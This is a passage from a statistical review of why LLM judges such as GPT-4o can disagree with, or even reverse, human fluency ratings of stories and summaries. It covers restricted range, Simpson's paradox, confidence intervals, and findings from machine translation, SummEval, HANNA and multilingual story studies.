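The formula assumes that the judge's scores rise with the human ratings along the same straight line in both groups, with the same scatter around it. A correlation of 0.9 falls to 0.72 when the spread halves, to 0.38 when it shrinks to a fifth, to 0.33 at a sixth and to 0.20 at a tenth. The English range is roughly a sixth of the Arabic one, but averages over many stories vary less than single stories, so that ratio is only a rough guide to how much the spread of individual scores shrank.

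A judge that is as good in English as in Arabic could therefore be expected to reach a correlation of only about 0.3 on these stories. The same arithmetic applies to the raters. If two raters' scores correlate at 0.9 over the wide range, and their errors stay the same size, the correlation should fall to about 0.2 when the spread of true quality shrinks to a sixth. The reported correlation of 0.0 is lower, but the difference is too small to show that the raters were less careful in English.

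The other criteria for the Egyptian stories fit this account well:

| Stories about Egypt | Range of human averages | Human–human correlation | GPT-4o's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency, English | 8.5 to 9.1 | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Coherence, English | 8.4 to 9.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Cultural relevance, English | 6.3 to 8.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Fluency, Arabic | 1.6 to 5.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Both correlations rise as the range widens. The English stories about China show a similar pattern, where the raters' correlations were 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 on criteria whose averages covered 0.8, 1.1 and 1.5 points. The Indonesian figures fit less well, because the fluency averages covered 1.4 points, more than in the Chinese set, yet the raters correlated at only 0.2. The correlation evidently depends a good deal on both the range and who does the rating.

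Like random error, a narrow range cannot change the sign of a correlation. In Thorndike's formula, r and u are both positive, so r_u can be arbitrarily close to zero but is always positive.

### When bad writing helps the judge

The same formula also implies that widening the range of quality will raise the judge–human correlation. One way to widen it is to have models write stories in a language in which some of them have little ability.

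Llama's Arabic stories written with facts from Mango averaged 1.8 for fluency from both the human raters and GPT-4o. Gemma's averaged 5.2 from the raters and 5.0 from GPT-4o. Suppose that GPT-4o could not tell better stories from worse ones by the same model, so that its correlation with the raters within each model's stories was zero, and that the raters' and GPT-4o's scores for each model's stories had a standard deviation of 1. Over the two sets of stories together, the correlation would still be 0.73, because GPT-4o scored Llama's Arabic, which was close to unreadable, far lower than Gemma's.

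GPT-4o may still judge Arabic well. Its 0.9 is higher than 0.73, and it may well order stories by the same model correctly. But the correlation in each language depends on both how well the judge reads the language and how unevenly the writer models write it, so comparing correlations between languages mixes the two. If three models all write excellent English but differ widely in Arabic, the judge can get a higher correlation in Arabic even though it understands English far better. A lack of training data can widen the differences between stories in a language, if it hurts some writer models more than others. The belief that it lowers these correlations assumes that those differences are equally large in every language.

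### Opposed tastes in a narrow range

A narrow range cannot reverse a correlation by itself, but it can expose a disagreement that a wide range would hide. An invented example shows how. Let the average human rating equal a story's real quality plus a bonus for ornate style, and let the judge's score equal real quality minus a penalty of the same size. If Q is the variance of quality and S the variance of the style effect, and the two are unrelated, the correlation is

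$$r = \frac{Q - S}{Q + S}$$

Suppose the style effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 points in both languages, so S = 0.25. If quality has a standard deviation of 2 points in Arabic, then Q = 4 and r = 0.88. If quality has a standard deviation of only 0.25 points in English, then Q = 0.0625 and r = −0.60. The correlation turns negative because the English stories vary less in quality, even though the raters and the judge have the same tastes in both languages.

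The two raters need not share this taste. If one gives a bonus twice as large and the other ignores style, their average rating is the same as before. The human–human correlation is then 0.89 in Arabic and 0.24 in English. Random error in the second person's ratings would bring the English value closer to zero, but it would also weaken the −0.60 correlation. To reach −0.60, the spread of quality must shrink to an eighth, which is somewhat more than the published averages suggest. If it shrank to a sixth, the correlation would be about −0.4.

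Freely chosen numbers can easily fit four correlations, so the match is not evidence that ornate style was the cause, or that the disagreement was about style at all. It does show that a difference in taste worth only half a point on a ten-point scale can produce a correlation of −0.6, provided the stories are nearly equal in every other respect.

### The precedent in machine translation

Machine translation researchers ran into this problem before anyone used language models as judges. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds a yearly contest in which teams submit translation systems and people rate the output. A companion contest tests automatic metrics such as BLEU by correlating their scores for the systems with the average human ratings. After the 2019 round, the organisers reported that metrics generally did worse when only the best systems were compared. *Unbabel's Participation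 in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020) tested its own metrics for the same problem.

*Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation in Many Languages via Zero-Shot Paraphrasing* (2020) compared metrics on the top four systems for each language pair in the 2019 contest. BLEU correlated negatively with human ratings in five pairs. Variants of BERTScore and YiSi-1, which use a language model to compare the meanings of words, each did so in at least two. Prism, the metric that the paper introduces, correlated positively in every pair, though not always strongly, and BLEURT correlated positively in every pair with English as the target language. The paper warns that a correlation over four systems is very unstable, but the differences between the metrics suggest that comparing only the top systems does not make a negative correlation inevitable.

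Correlations over all the submitted systems are usually much higher, partly because of outliers, systems far better or worse than the rest. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, showed that outliers often give researchers unwarranted confidence in a metric. For example, if people rate four good systems 80, 81, 82 and 83, and a metric gives them 33, 32, 31 and 30, the correlation is −1. Adding a fifth system that people rate 40 and the metric scores 10 raises the correlation to 0.98, although the metric still ranks the four good systems in reverse order.

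Llama's Arabic stories resemble the output of that fifth system. The English stories about Egypt resemble the output of the top four, because every writer model scores close to 9 and there is no obvious failure for the judge to detect.

Earlier work on machine translation also found a gap between system-level correlations and those over single texts. For translation into English, BLEU's correlations were above 0.9 over systems but below 0.5 over individual segments, usually sentences, according to *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019).

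Mathur and colleagues switched to comparing systems two at a time, as did *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task*, so that a weak system adds only a few easy comparisons and cannot dominate the result. Mathur and colleagues also counted how often a given improvement in a metric led to the wrong decision, either accepting a difference that people couldn't reliably see or rejecting one that they could. For the fluency of English stories about Egypt with Mango facts, GPT-4o put all three pairs of writer models in the opposite order from the human raters. A random ordering of three models would do that one time in six.

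### Opposite rankings of the writer models

A third possible explanation is that GPT-4o ranks the writer models in the reverse of the human raters' order. With Mango facts, the models' average fluency scores were 9.1, 8.9 and 8.6 from the raters and 7.2, 7.5 and 7.7 from GPT-4o, which gives a correlation of −0.97.

Three points can produce a correlation that strong by accident. If there were no true relationship, and the averages varied normally, a value of −0.97 or lower would still turn up about 7 per cent of the time. But the other human averages suggest that the raters' ranking was not an accident:

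| Human fluency averages, English | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, no added knowledge | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 |
| Egypt, Mango facts | 9.1 | 8.9 | 8.6 |
| Egypt, a chain from the graph | 9.1 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| China, no added knowledge | 8.4 | 8.7 | 8.8 |
| China, Mango facts | 8.4 | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| China, a chain from the graph | 9.0 | 8.9 | 9.2 |
| Indonesia, no added knowledge | 8.1 | 7.5 | 8.7 |
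| Indonesia, Mango facts | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.5 |
| Indonesia, a chain from the graph | 8.4 | 8.3 | 8.9 |

Gemma came last in all three Egyptian setups and first in all six others. Differences between models account for about three-quarters of the variance among the nine Egyptian averages, and differences between setups of the same model account for the rest.

GPT-4o's ranking was steadier. With Mango facts, it gave Llama the lowest fluency score in all three countries. Its averages correlate with the human ones at 0.98 for China and 0.94 for Indonesia, but at −0.97 for Egypt, mainly because the human ranking changed. The Egyptian raters, or one of them, seem to have liked something in Llama's English that the Chinese and Indonesian raters didn't, or to have disliked something in Gemma's. The models wrote different stories for each country, so the prose may also have differed. Either way, the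 −0.97 is not evidence that GPT-4o judged fluency less well when the setting was Egypt.

A reversed ranking of models can make a correlation over individual stories negative even if the judge orders each model's own stories perfectly. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds inside every group changes sign when someone pools the groups. In this invented case, three models wrote three stories each:

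| Writer model | Human ratings | Judge's scores | Human average | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 9, 10 | 4, 5, 6 | 9 | 5 |
| B | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 4, 5, 6 | 8, 9, 10 | 5 | 9 |

Within each model the correlation is 1. Over the three averages it is −1. Over all nine stories it is −0.6.

The pooled value comes from splitting the covariance into a part between the models and a part within them. To get the part between the models, replace every story's score with its model's average. To get the part within them, subtract that average from each score. The sum of the products is −24 between the models and 6 within them, which makes −18. The squared deviations add up to 30 for the humans and 30 for the judge, and −18/30 = −0.6. In general,

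$$r = r_B\sqrt{B_H B_J} + r_W\sqrt{(1 - B_H)(1 - B_J)}$$

where r_B is the correlation between the models' averages, r_W is the correlation within models, and B_H and B_J are the shares of the human and judge variance that lie between the models. In the example both shares are 24/30, or 0.8, so the averages outweigh everything else.

The averages in that example range over four points. In the Egyptian set they range over only half a point, and the scores of single stories must vary by more than that because the rubric defines only whole-number scores. For GPT-4o to give an average of 7.5, some stories must score 7 or lower and others 8 or higher. Differences between the models' averages can account for at most 17 per cent of the variance in GPT-4o's scores for the Mango stories, and only if every score is as close to its model's average as whole numbers allow. The limit for the human scores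 is higher, at 51 per cent, because the average of two raters can also fall on a half point.

With those limits, the reversed ranking contributes at most −0.97 × √(0.17 × 0.51), or about −0.29, to a story-level correlation. Rounding in the published averages could raise that limit to about −0.4. If GPT-4o's and the humans' scores both had a more realistic standard deviation of 0.7 around the overall average, the contribution would be only about −0.08. A story-level correlation of −0.6 among these stories therefore requires GPT-4o's scores to be negatively correlated with the raters' among stories by the same model as well, at roughly −0.4 to −0.6.

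If the −0.6 is a system-level correlation, this limit doesn't apply, and the reversed ranking would be enough to explain it. However, the fluency averages for China are evidence against that reading, and so are two other comparisons. For the fluency of English stories about Indonesia, the Mango averages correlate at 0.94, but the reported correlation is 0.1. For the cultural relevance of English stories about Egypt, the human averages with Mango facts were 7.0 for Llama, 7.3 for Qwen and 6.8 for Gemma, and GPT-4o's were 6.6, 6.6 and 7.0. These correlate at −0.80, but the reported correlation is +0.4. If the reported values were system-level correlations, the other six pairs of averages would have to undo the pattern in all three cases.

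### Chance

How far a correlation can stray by luck depends mostly on the number of data points. The usual way to put an interval around r is a transformation that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1 + r}{1 - r}, \qquad \text{standard error of } z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n - 3}}$$

For r = −0.6, Fisher's z is −0.693. With 25 data points, the standard error of z is 1/√22, or 0.213. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so z ranges from −1.11 to −0.28, which converts back to correlations of −0.80 to −0.27. The transformation is needed because r cannot go below −1, so its sampling errors are lopsided near the ends of the scale.

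| What the correlation might cover | Data points | 95 per cent interval around −0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Every English story about Egypt | 225 | −0.68 to −0.51 |
| The stories from one setup | 75 | −0.73 to −0.43 |
| One story for each subtopic | 25 | −0.80 to −0.27 |
| The nine averages | 9 | −0.90 to 0.11 |

The interval is well below zero with 25 or more stories, but with nine averages it extends to weak positive correlations.

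These intervals are too narrow for two reasons. First, Fisher's formula assumes independent data points, but the 225 stories share 25 subtopics and three writer models. A rater who dislikes funeral vocabulary, for example, may give lower scores to all nine stories about mourning clothes. Second, the −0.6 was singled out because it was the lowest of 18 correlations between GPT-4o and the human raters, and the lowest of 18 estimates tends to be below the true value. A standard correction for picking one result out of 18 widens the interval for 25 stories to between −0.87 and −0.06, which barely excludes zero. For nine averages, the corrected interval runs from −0.96 to 0.48. If each of the nine English correlations were calculated from nine averages and none reflected a real relationship, the chance that at least one would be −0.6 or lower is about one in three.

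Fisher's interval also assumes roughly normal scores without extreme outliers, and an outlier affects the correlation more when the other scores fall in a narrow range. For example, suppose the judge's scores and the human averages are uncorrelated across 24 stories, and both have a standard deviation of half a point. Adding one story that the human average puts four points below the others and the judge puts two and a half points above them makes the correlation −0.60. If that story were one of 225 instead of 25, the correlation would be only −0.15.

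A story in the wrong language could contribute to a negative correlation. The rubric gives no score for this case, so raters would have had to choose their own. If a small model answered an English request in good Arabic, one rater might give it a 1 for ignoring the instruction, the other a 9 for the prose, and GPT-4o a 10. The human average would be 5, and because the two raters disagreed, the correlation between them could stay near zero. No published figure suggests that this happened, but a scatter plot of the scores would show whether it did.

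### Which explanations survive

Random error and a narrow range together make a correlation near zero unsurprising, but they don't explain a negative one. Chance is a serious possibility if the correlation was calculated from nine averages, but a weak explanation if it was calculated from 225 stories with no extreme outliers. The ranking of Llama, Qwen and Gemma is reversed in the published averages, but this effect is too small to produce −0.6 across individual stories.

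If the correlation is across stories, the most likely explanation is that GPT-4o and at least one of the Egyptian raters responded in opposite ways to some feature of the prose, and that the stories were too similar for other differences to outweigh it. That feature might be sentence length, ornament, repetition or the handling of Arabic terms. A few unusual stories could also produce the same correlation. Neither explanation involves a shortage of English training data or implies that GPT-4o would misjudge the fluency of English stories that differed more from one another.

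The scores for each story would settle most of these questions. The data would need one row per story, with GPT-4o's score, each rater's score, the writer model, the setup and the subtopic. The number of rows would determine the width of the confidence interval. Subtracting each writer model's average from its stories' scores and recomputing r would remove the effect of the reversed ranking, so a value that stayed near −0.6 would confirm a disagreement about individual stories. Correlating GPT-4o's scores with each rater's separately would show whether one rater's taste was responsible. If so, the two correlations might be about −0.85 and 0, whereas a disagreement with both raters would give values nearer −0.42 each. Dropping the stories with the most extreme scores, or using Spearman's correlation, would test whether outliers were responsible.

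Identifying the feature would require the texts as well as the scores. Even then, with only two raters, the result might reflect one Egyptian reader's taste, which would not reveal much about how other Egyptians read English. Having several more Egyptians rate the same stories would show whether GPT-4o disagreed with Egyptian readers in general or only with one of the two raters.

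## Stories and summaries judged in English

A shortage of training data or an unfamiliar culture is unlikely to explain why an LLM judge and human raters disagree about English texts with no foreign setting. Studies of such texts therefore show how much disagreement to expect even without a second language or culture. They mostly report weak positive correlations on individual stories. A study of news summaries reports negative agreement on fluency, but it uses Krippendorff's alpha, which can be negative even when the judge and the raters rank the texts in a similar order.

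### Ranking writers and ranking stories

*Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel, 2024) is an early check of LLM judges against human ratings. It used HANNA, a set of 1,056 short stories written in response to 96 prompts from WritingPrompts, a dataset of story ideas and replies from Reddit. People wrote some of the stories, and older language models such as GPT-2 wrote the rest. According to *Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025), three native English speakers from Amazon Mechanical Turk rated each story. The six criteria were relevance to the prompt, coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity. Fluency was not a criterion.

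Four language models then scored the stories, three times with each of four prompts. With the simplest prompt, the models had to give only a score from 1 to 5. With the other three, they also had to give an explanation. One of those three included the human raters' guidelines, and another included a human-written story on the same idea.

The best judge was StableBeluga-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters. With the plainest prompt, its Kendall correlation with the human ratings of single stories averaged 0.25 over the six criteria. The other three judges, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo, reached between 0.16 and 0.20. When Chhun and colleagues instead correlated the average scores of the writer models, StableBeluga reached 0.70. A single human rater reached 0.73 on the same test, but that figure is slightly inflated because the rater's own scores form part of the human average.

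With no ties, a Kendall correlation of 0.25 means that the judge orders five out of eight pairs of stories as people do, compared with four by guessing. A correlation of 0.70 means that it matches people on 85 per cent of pairs.

Asking the judges for an explanation made almost no difference. Adding the guidelines tended to lower the correlations for every judge, so a detailed rubric does not guarantee better agreement. But these were small or early models, and newer ones may make better use of guidelines.

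StableBeluga's scores were highly consistent over three runs, with ICCs between 0.80 and 0.93, so erratic judging does not explain the low story-level figure. The human ratings were much less reliable. The ICC for the average of three raters ranged from 0.28 for surprise to 0.56 for complexity, which would by itself limit a flawless judge to a Pearson correlation of about 0.53 on surprise and 0.75 on complexity. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists this modest agreement among HANNA's limitations, along with the use of raters who were not literary experts.

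### What averaging does to the correlation

Suppose that each score is the sum of the writer model's general level and something particular to the story. Suppose also that the judge and the raters agree completely about the first part and not at all about the second. If the writer's level accounts for a share v of the variance in both sets of scores, the correlation over single stories is v. Averaging n stories per writer divides the variance of the second part by n, so the correlation between the averages is

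$$r_{\text{system}} = \frac{v}{v + (1 - v)/n}$$

With v = 0.1, the correlation is 0.1 for single stories, 0.53 for averages of ten stories and 0.91 for averages of 96, the number of stories per writer in HANNA. This hypothetical judge ranks the writers almost perfectly even though its scores don't distinguish a writer's best story from its worst.

HANNA's writers also differ widely in average score. StableBeluga gave the human-written stories an average of 3.42, GPT-2's stories 2.63, and those by HINT, an older story generator, only 1.49. Differences that large are easy to detect with 96 stories per writer.

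Averaging scores does not remove a disagreement that affects all of a model's stories. If a judge marks down a model for ending every story with a moral, and human raters do not, the model's average falls as much as its individual scores. Some of StableBeluga's disagreement with human raters seems to have been of this kind. For normally distributed scores, a Kendall correlation of 0.25 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.38. Putting that value into the formula gives a predicted Kendall correlation of about 0.88 between the averages, well above the 0.70 that Chhun and colleagues found.

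Averaging over raters helps for the same reason. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 people rated 140 samples of second-language speech. One trained rater's fluency scores had a reliability of 0.371, while the average of all 80 had a reliability of about 0.98. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of three such raters would have a reliability of 0.64. These figures are for speech and may differ for stories, but most story studies have only two or three raters per story, so their human averages still contain a good deal of error.

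### A judge compared with one careful reader

*Retell, Reward, Repeat* (Liu, Muston and colleagues, 2026) allows a direct comparison between a judge and a single reader. It used five-sentence stories, the same length as those about Egypt. The researchers changed one event near the start of each story, such as having a plane crash instead of land, and each writer had to produce a new ending. For each of 50 stories, they kept one human ending and three by small language models, for 200 retellings in total.

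Three of the paper's authors rated the retellings without knowing who had written them. They used three-point scales for whether the text was free of contradictions (logical), whether its events were sensibly connected (rational), and whether it was as complete as the original. They also marked plot stages, such as a disruption and an attempt to repair it, and a formula turned the number of stages into a "narrativity" score.

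The table gives Spearman correlations. The human column shows the average correlation between one annotator and the median of the other two, and the judges' columns show each judge's correlation with the median of all three annotators.

| Criterion | One human | Gemini 3 Flash | M-Prometheus 14B | Selene 1 Mini 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| Rational | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
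| Complete | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Narrativity | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.39 |

Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose Google model, had an average correlation of 0.44, and the typical annotator averaged 0.40. The comparison slightly favours Gemini, because it was compared with the median of three people and each annotator with the median of only two, which contains more error. If the annotators were equally reliable, one of them would also reach about 0.44 against three others. Gemini was therefore about as good as one more annotator.

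Selene, a small model specialised for evaluation, had a correlation of −0.05 on logic. With 200 retellings, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.19 to 0.09, so Selene's scores were unrelated to the human ones. Logic was also the criterion on which people agreed least. In one story, a man goes to buy a bicycle, forgets his money, and then looks for something else he can afford. Two annotators gave it full marks, and one of them reasoned that he might still have his everyday cash. The third gave it the lowest mark, because a man without money can afford nothing, so no single score could agree with all three.

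### Higher scores for machine-written prose

Weak judges and old stories don't fully explain the low correlations in HANNA. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) uses 100 human-written stories from WritingPrompts and 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The LLM judge, Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, and 115 volunteers scored the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities connected with creativity.

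The judge gave every machine-written story a 5 on six of the eleven qualities, including fluency. Correlation is undefined when one set of scores never varies, so Tutone and colleagues compared the judge's scores with people's on the human-written stories. The highest Kendall correlation was 0.31, for elaboration (richness of detail). The correlation was 0.23 for overall creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Agreement was statistically significant but weak for seven qualities, including fluency.

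This order makes sense because a judge can recognise detail from the words on the page, whereas surprise depends on what the reader expected. The judge's creativity scores also correlated most strongly with its elaboration scores, while the volunteers' creativity scores correlated more strongly with their scores for novelty, originality and surprise. Chhun and colleagues had already suggested that judges might respond mainly to vocabulary, syntax and grammar, whichever criterion the prompt names.

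But the human ratings in this comparison were weak too. Each story received only 2.2 ratings on average. Of the 115 volunteers, 105 were native Italian speakers, and the website offered every story in English and in a machine translation into Italian. Some volunteers may therefore have rated the fluency of the translation, which makes this a poor test of how well the judge assessed the English.

The judge's average scores also favoured the machine-written stories more than people's did:

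| Quality | People: human-written | People: machine-written | Judge: human-written | Judge: machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Creativity overall | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

The judge scored the two kinds of story further apart than the volunteers did on nine of the eleven qualities, and its gap on fluency was three times theirs. But on overall creativity the gaps were almost equal, at 0.10 and 0.11 points. Only the judge's was statistically significant, because its scores hardly varied. The maximum score of 5 may also have hidden a stronger preference.

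Tutone and colleagues call this pattern self-preference, although Llama 3.3 70B wrote none of the stories. A general preference for machine-written prose would fit the results better. Self-preference in the strict sense is hard to measure, because a model may score its own text higher simply for being better (*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, 2026).

One solution is to compare each judge with other judges of the same texts. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for written feedback on stories. Gemma and Llama judges chose feedback by smaller models of their own family 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points more often than the other judges did. A Qwen judge chose its own family's feedback 2.8 points less often. In the study by Chhun and colleagues, StableBeluga scored stories by five newer models, including itself, and gave its own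 stories the lowest average.

These effects are small and inconsistent, and they could hardly account for the reversal on the Egyptian stories, none of which GPT-4o wrote.

### Negative alpha on fluency

News summaries offer a closer test of fluency, because experts have rated a large set of them for it. The set, SummEval, contains 1,600 summaries that 16 systems produced from 100 English news articles. Three people with a background in summarisation research and five crowd workers scored each summary from 1 to 5. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had two open models of about 27 billion parameters, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, score the same summaries.

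The table shows Krippendorff's alpha over all 1,600 summaries. The first three columns compare each source with the median of the three experts, and the last compares one expert with the median of the other two.

| Criterion | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Crowd workers | One expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.65 | 0.55 | −0.35 | 0.75 |
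| Fluency | −0.38 | −0.19 | −0.39 | 0.57 |
| Relevance | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.42 |

On the 320 summaries that Haldar and colleagues set aside for their main tests, the fluency values, which are not correlations, were −0.419 for Gemma and −0.106 for Qwen. Both judges still tended to give higher fluency scores to the summaries that the experts rated more fluent. Kendall's correlation between the judges' fluency scores and the experts' was 0.251 for Gemma and 0.299 for Qwen.

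For alpha, the disagreement expected by chance is that between two scores drawn at random from a pool of everyone's scores. Suppose experts give eight summaries a 5 and two summaries a 4, and a judge scores each one exactly two points lower. The judge's ranking is perfect, and Pearson's r is 1. The squared difference is 4 for every summary. In the pool of 20 scores, however, many random pairs consist of two 5s or two 3s, so the average squared difference is only 2.44. Then

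$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{4}{2.44} = -0.64$$

With the same two-point gap, alpha was still 0.71 for the four stories that people rated 2, 4, 6 and 8, because their quality varied more. A negative alpha of this kind therefore requires both scores that are close together and a judge that scores consistently higher or lower than people do.

Skewed scores can also push a chance-corrected measure below zero, even when neither rater scores higher overall. *Rating Roulette* gives the example of two raters who choose between two labels and both use the same one 95 per cent of the time. They would agree on 90.5 per cent of items by chance, so actual agreement of 90 per cent is slightly worse than chance.

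SummEval's fluency ratings are skewed high, with a median expert rating of 5 for 86 per cent of the summaries. Gemma matched the experts' score exactly on only 13 per cent of summaries and Qwen on 25 per cent, and most of their other scores were lower than the experts'. A judge that gave every summary a 5 would match the experts 86 per cent of the time, but its alpha would be slightly below zero and it would be useless for finding bad summaries.

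Haldar and colleagues also tested the effect of the scale directly. Using 1,280 of the summaries, they fitted a rule that converts each judge's fluency scores to the experts' scale without reversing the order of any two summaries. On the 320 test summaries, this raised alpha from −0.419 to 0.286 for Gemma and from −0.106 to 0.293 for Qwen. Because the rule could not reverse the judges' rankings, the negative values must have come from where the judges placed their scores on the scale.

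*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also found that judges can agree with human raters on the order of summaries but not on the level of scores, or the reverse, using all four SummEval criteria together. It estimates how often a judge's score matches the other raters at least as well as a randomly chosen rater's score does. GPT-4o had the highest Pearson correlation of six judges, 0.54, but passed this comparison only 48 per cent of the time, while Mistral 7B passed it 62 per cent of the time with a correlation of 0.12. In a test on smaller samples, adding four scored examples to GPT-4o's prompt raised its correlation only from 0.52 to 0.58, but raised its pass rate from 49 to 74 per cent.

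### A rubric that penalises lowercase text

The judges may have given low fluency scores because the SummEval summaries are entirely in lower case and many have stray spaces before punctuation marks. Under SummEval's definition of fluency, a summary should have no formatting problems or capitalisation errors. The rubric that Haldar and colleagues wrote reserves a 5 for text with no formatting problems of any kind, so a judge that applied it literally could not give any of these summaries a 5.

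The experts worked from the same definition and evidently overlooked the missing capitals. Because the fault affects every summary, it would lower all the judge's scores by a similar amount and leave their order mostly intact. The alpha and Kendall values show this pattern. Haldar and colleagues say only that the rubric may contribute. Restoring the capitals and scoring the summaries again would easily show whether the missing capitals lowered the scores.

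The rubric cannot fully explain the low alpha, since the crowd workers never saw it and their alpha was just as low. Their scores were more evenly spread, with 4 as the most common, and they gave each summary similar scores on all four criteria. They may have been rating overall quality rather than each criterion separately.

Other studies have used SummEval with different instructions. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) compared the fluency prompts in three papers. One prompt includes the original definition but confuses poor fluency in writing with a speech disorder, another has no definition, and the third has a newly invented one. Some studies also replace the five-point scale with one of 1–3 or 1–100. Low agreement on "fluency" can therefore mean that the judge and the raters were scoring different things.

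In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three other judges repeatedly on SummEval. All three agreed poorly with their own earlier fluency scores, although two of them repeated their scores fairly reliably for coherence and for consistency with the article. Such random variation cannot explain the negative alphas of Gemma and Qwen, because Haldar and colleagues calculated each score from the model's probabilities for the digits 1 to 5, which gives the same result every time.

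### What the judges' internal states contained

Even after the scale was corrected, the judges agreed with the experts much less than the experts agreed with one another. Haldar and colleagues therefore looked for information about fluency that the models had computed but that was not reflected in their scores.

At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. Haldar and colleagues recorded this list at a late layer, just before each judge produced its score. They then used a sparse autoencoder to convert it into a much longer list whose entries, called features, are almost all zero. For fluency, 42 of Gemma's features and 60 of Qwen's were active disproportionately often on summaries the experts had rated well or on those they had rated badly. A simple regression model, called a probe, learned to predict the expert ratings from those features.

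| Prediction of expert fluency ratings | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's own score | −0.419 | −0.106 |
| The score, converted to the experts' scale | 0.286 | 0.293 |
| The judge's probabilities for all five scores | 0.380 | 0.392 |
| Probe of selected internal features | 0.558 | 0.600 |

The values are alphas on the 320 test summaries. Most of the improvement comes from learning how the experts used the scale, which requires only the judge's output. Adding the internal features raises alpha by about another 0.2, which is evidence that the models encoded information about fluency that their scores did not convey.

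The probe's performance may be inflated because summaries of the same articles and by the same systems appeared in both the training and test sets. It could have learned to recognise good systems instead of fluent sentences. However, a probe that used only surface properties, such as sentence length, punctuation and repeated phrases, did not usefully predict fluency. The results also don't show that the judges use these features when they produce a score.

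A similar gap appears in stories. In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025), the models' internal states distinguished coherent from incoherent stories, but their ratings barely did. Even the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, rated the coherent stories only 1.66 points higher on a seven-point scale. Asking for a true-or-false answer didn't help.

Probes require access to a model's internal states, so outside researchers could not use them on GPT-4o. It is therefore unknown whether GPT-4o's internal states contained information about the Egyptian stories that matched the raters' judgments more closely than its output did.

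### How far the English results explain the Egyptian ones

GPT-4o gave the English stories lower fluency scores than the human averages, and the SummEval results suggest that this gap is ordinary. When nearly all the texts are good, judges can score fluency much lower than human experts do, even if everything is in English and about everyday news.

Weak correlations on fluency are not unusual either. The Kendall values of 0.251 and 0.299 would correspond to Pearson correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.45 if the scores were normally distributed, but SummEval's scores are not. Those correlations are higher than the 0.1 that GPT-4o reached on English stories about China and Indonesia, so these results explain at most part of GPT-4o's low correlation.

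These English results do not explain the −0.6 correlation that Tonga and colleagues found. The negative alphas came from differences in score level, which do not affect Pearson's r, the measure Tonga and colleagues used. The closest result to a reversed ranking in these English studies is Selene's −0.05 on logic, which is indistinguishable from zero.

English-only studies also provide little evidence about readers who learned English as an additional language. The exception is the mostly Italian volunteers, whose fluency ratings agreed weakly with the judge's, but some of them may have read the stories in Italian. A better comparison would have native English speakers and Egyptians rate the same English stories about Egypt. If GPT-4o's scores correlated positively with the first group's ratings and negatively with the second's, the reversal would depend on who was reading. If both correlations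 were negative, the cause would more likely be how GPT-4o scored those particular stories.

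## Stories in Persian, Polish and Chinese

The Egyptian raters had probably learned English as an additional language, which might explain the negative correlation if LLM judges agree poorly with such readers. But *SRS-Stories* (Kamzela, Lango and Dušek, 2025) recruited only second-language readers, and its judge's scores for English stories still correlated at about 0.5 with the human ratings. The correlations were lower for Chinese and close to zero for Polish.

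### Second-language readers

SRS-Stories generates reading practice for language learners. It gives Llama 3.1 70B ten words that the learner wants to learn and asks for a story of 500 to 750 words that uses each of them at least three times. A program then lists any other words that the learner wouldn't know, and the model rewrites the story without them. Qwen2.5 72B judged the stories. It had to list a story's grammatical errors, or analyse its coherence or interest, before giving a grade from 1 to 5.

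Twenty people from the recruitment site Prolific rated the stories. All were fluent in the language of the stories but had a different first language. Each rated ten of the 200 stories, so each story apparently received only one rating.

| Language | Stories | Grammar, Pearson | Grammar, Spearman | Coherence, Pearson | Coherence, Spearman | Interest, Pearson | Interest, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
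| English | 100 | 0.557 | 0.383 | 0.507 | 0.280 | 0.456 | 0.465 |
| Chinese | 50 | 0.281 | 0.298 | 0.426 | 0.326 | 0.349 | 0.336 |
| Polish | 50 | 0.212 | 0.218 | −0.149 | −0.158 | 0.070 | 0.092 |

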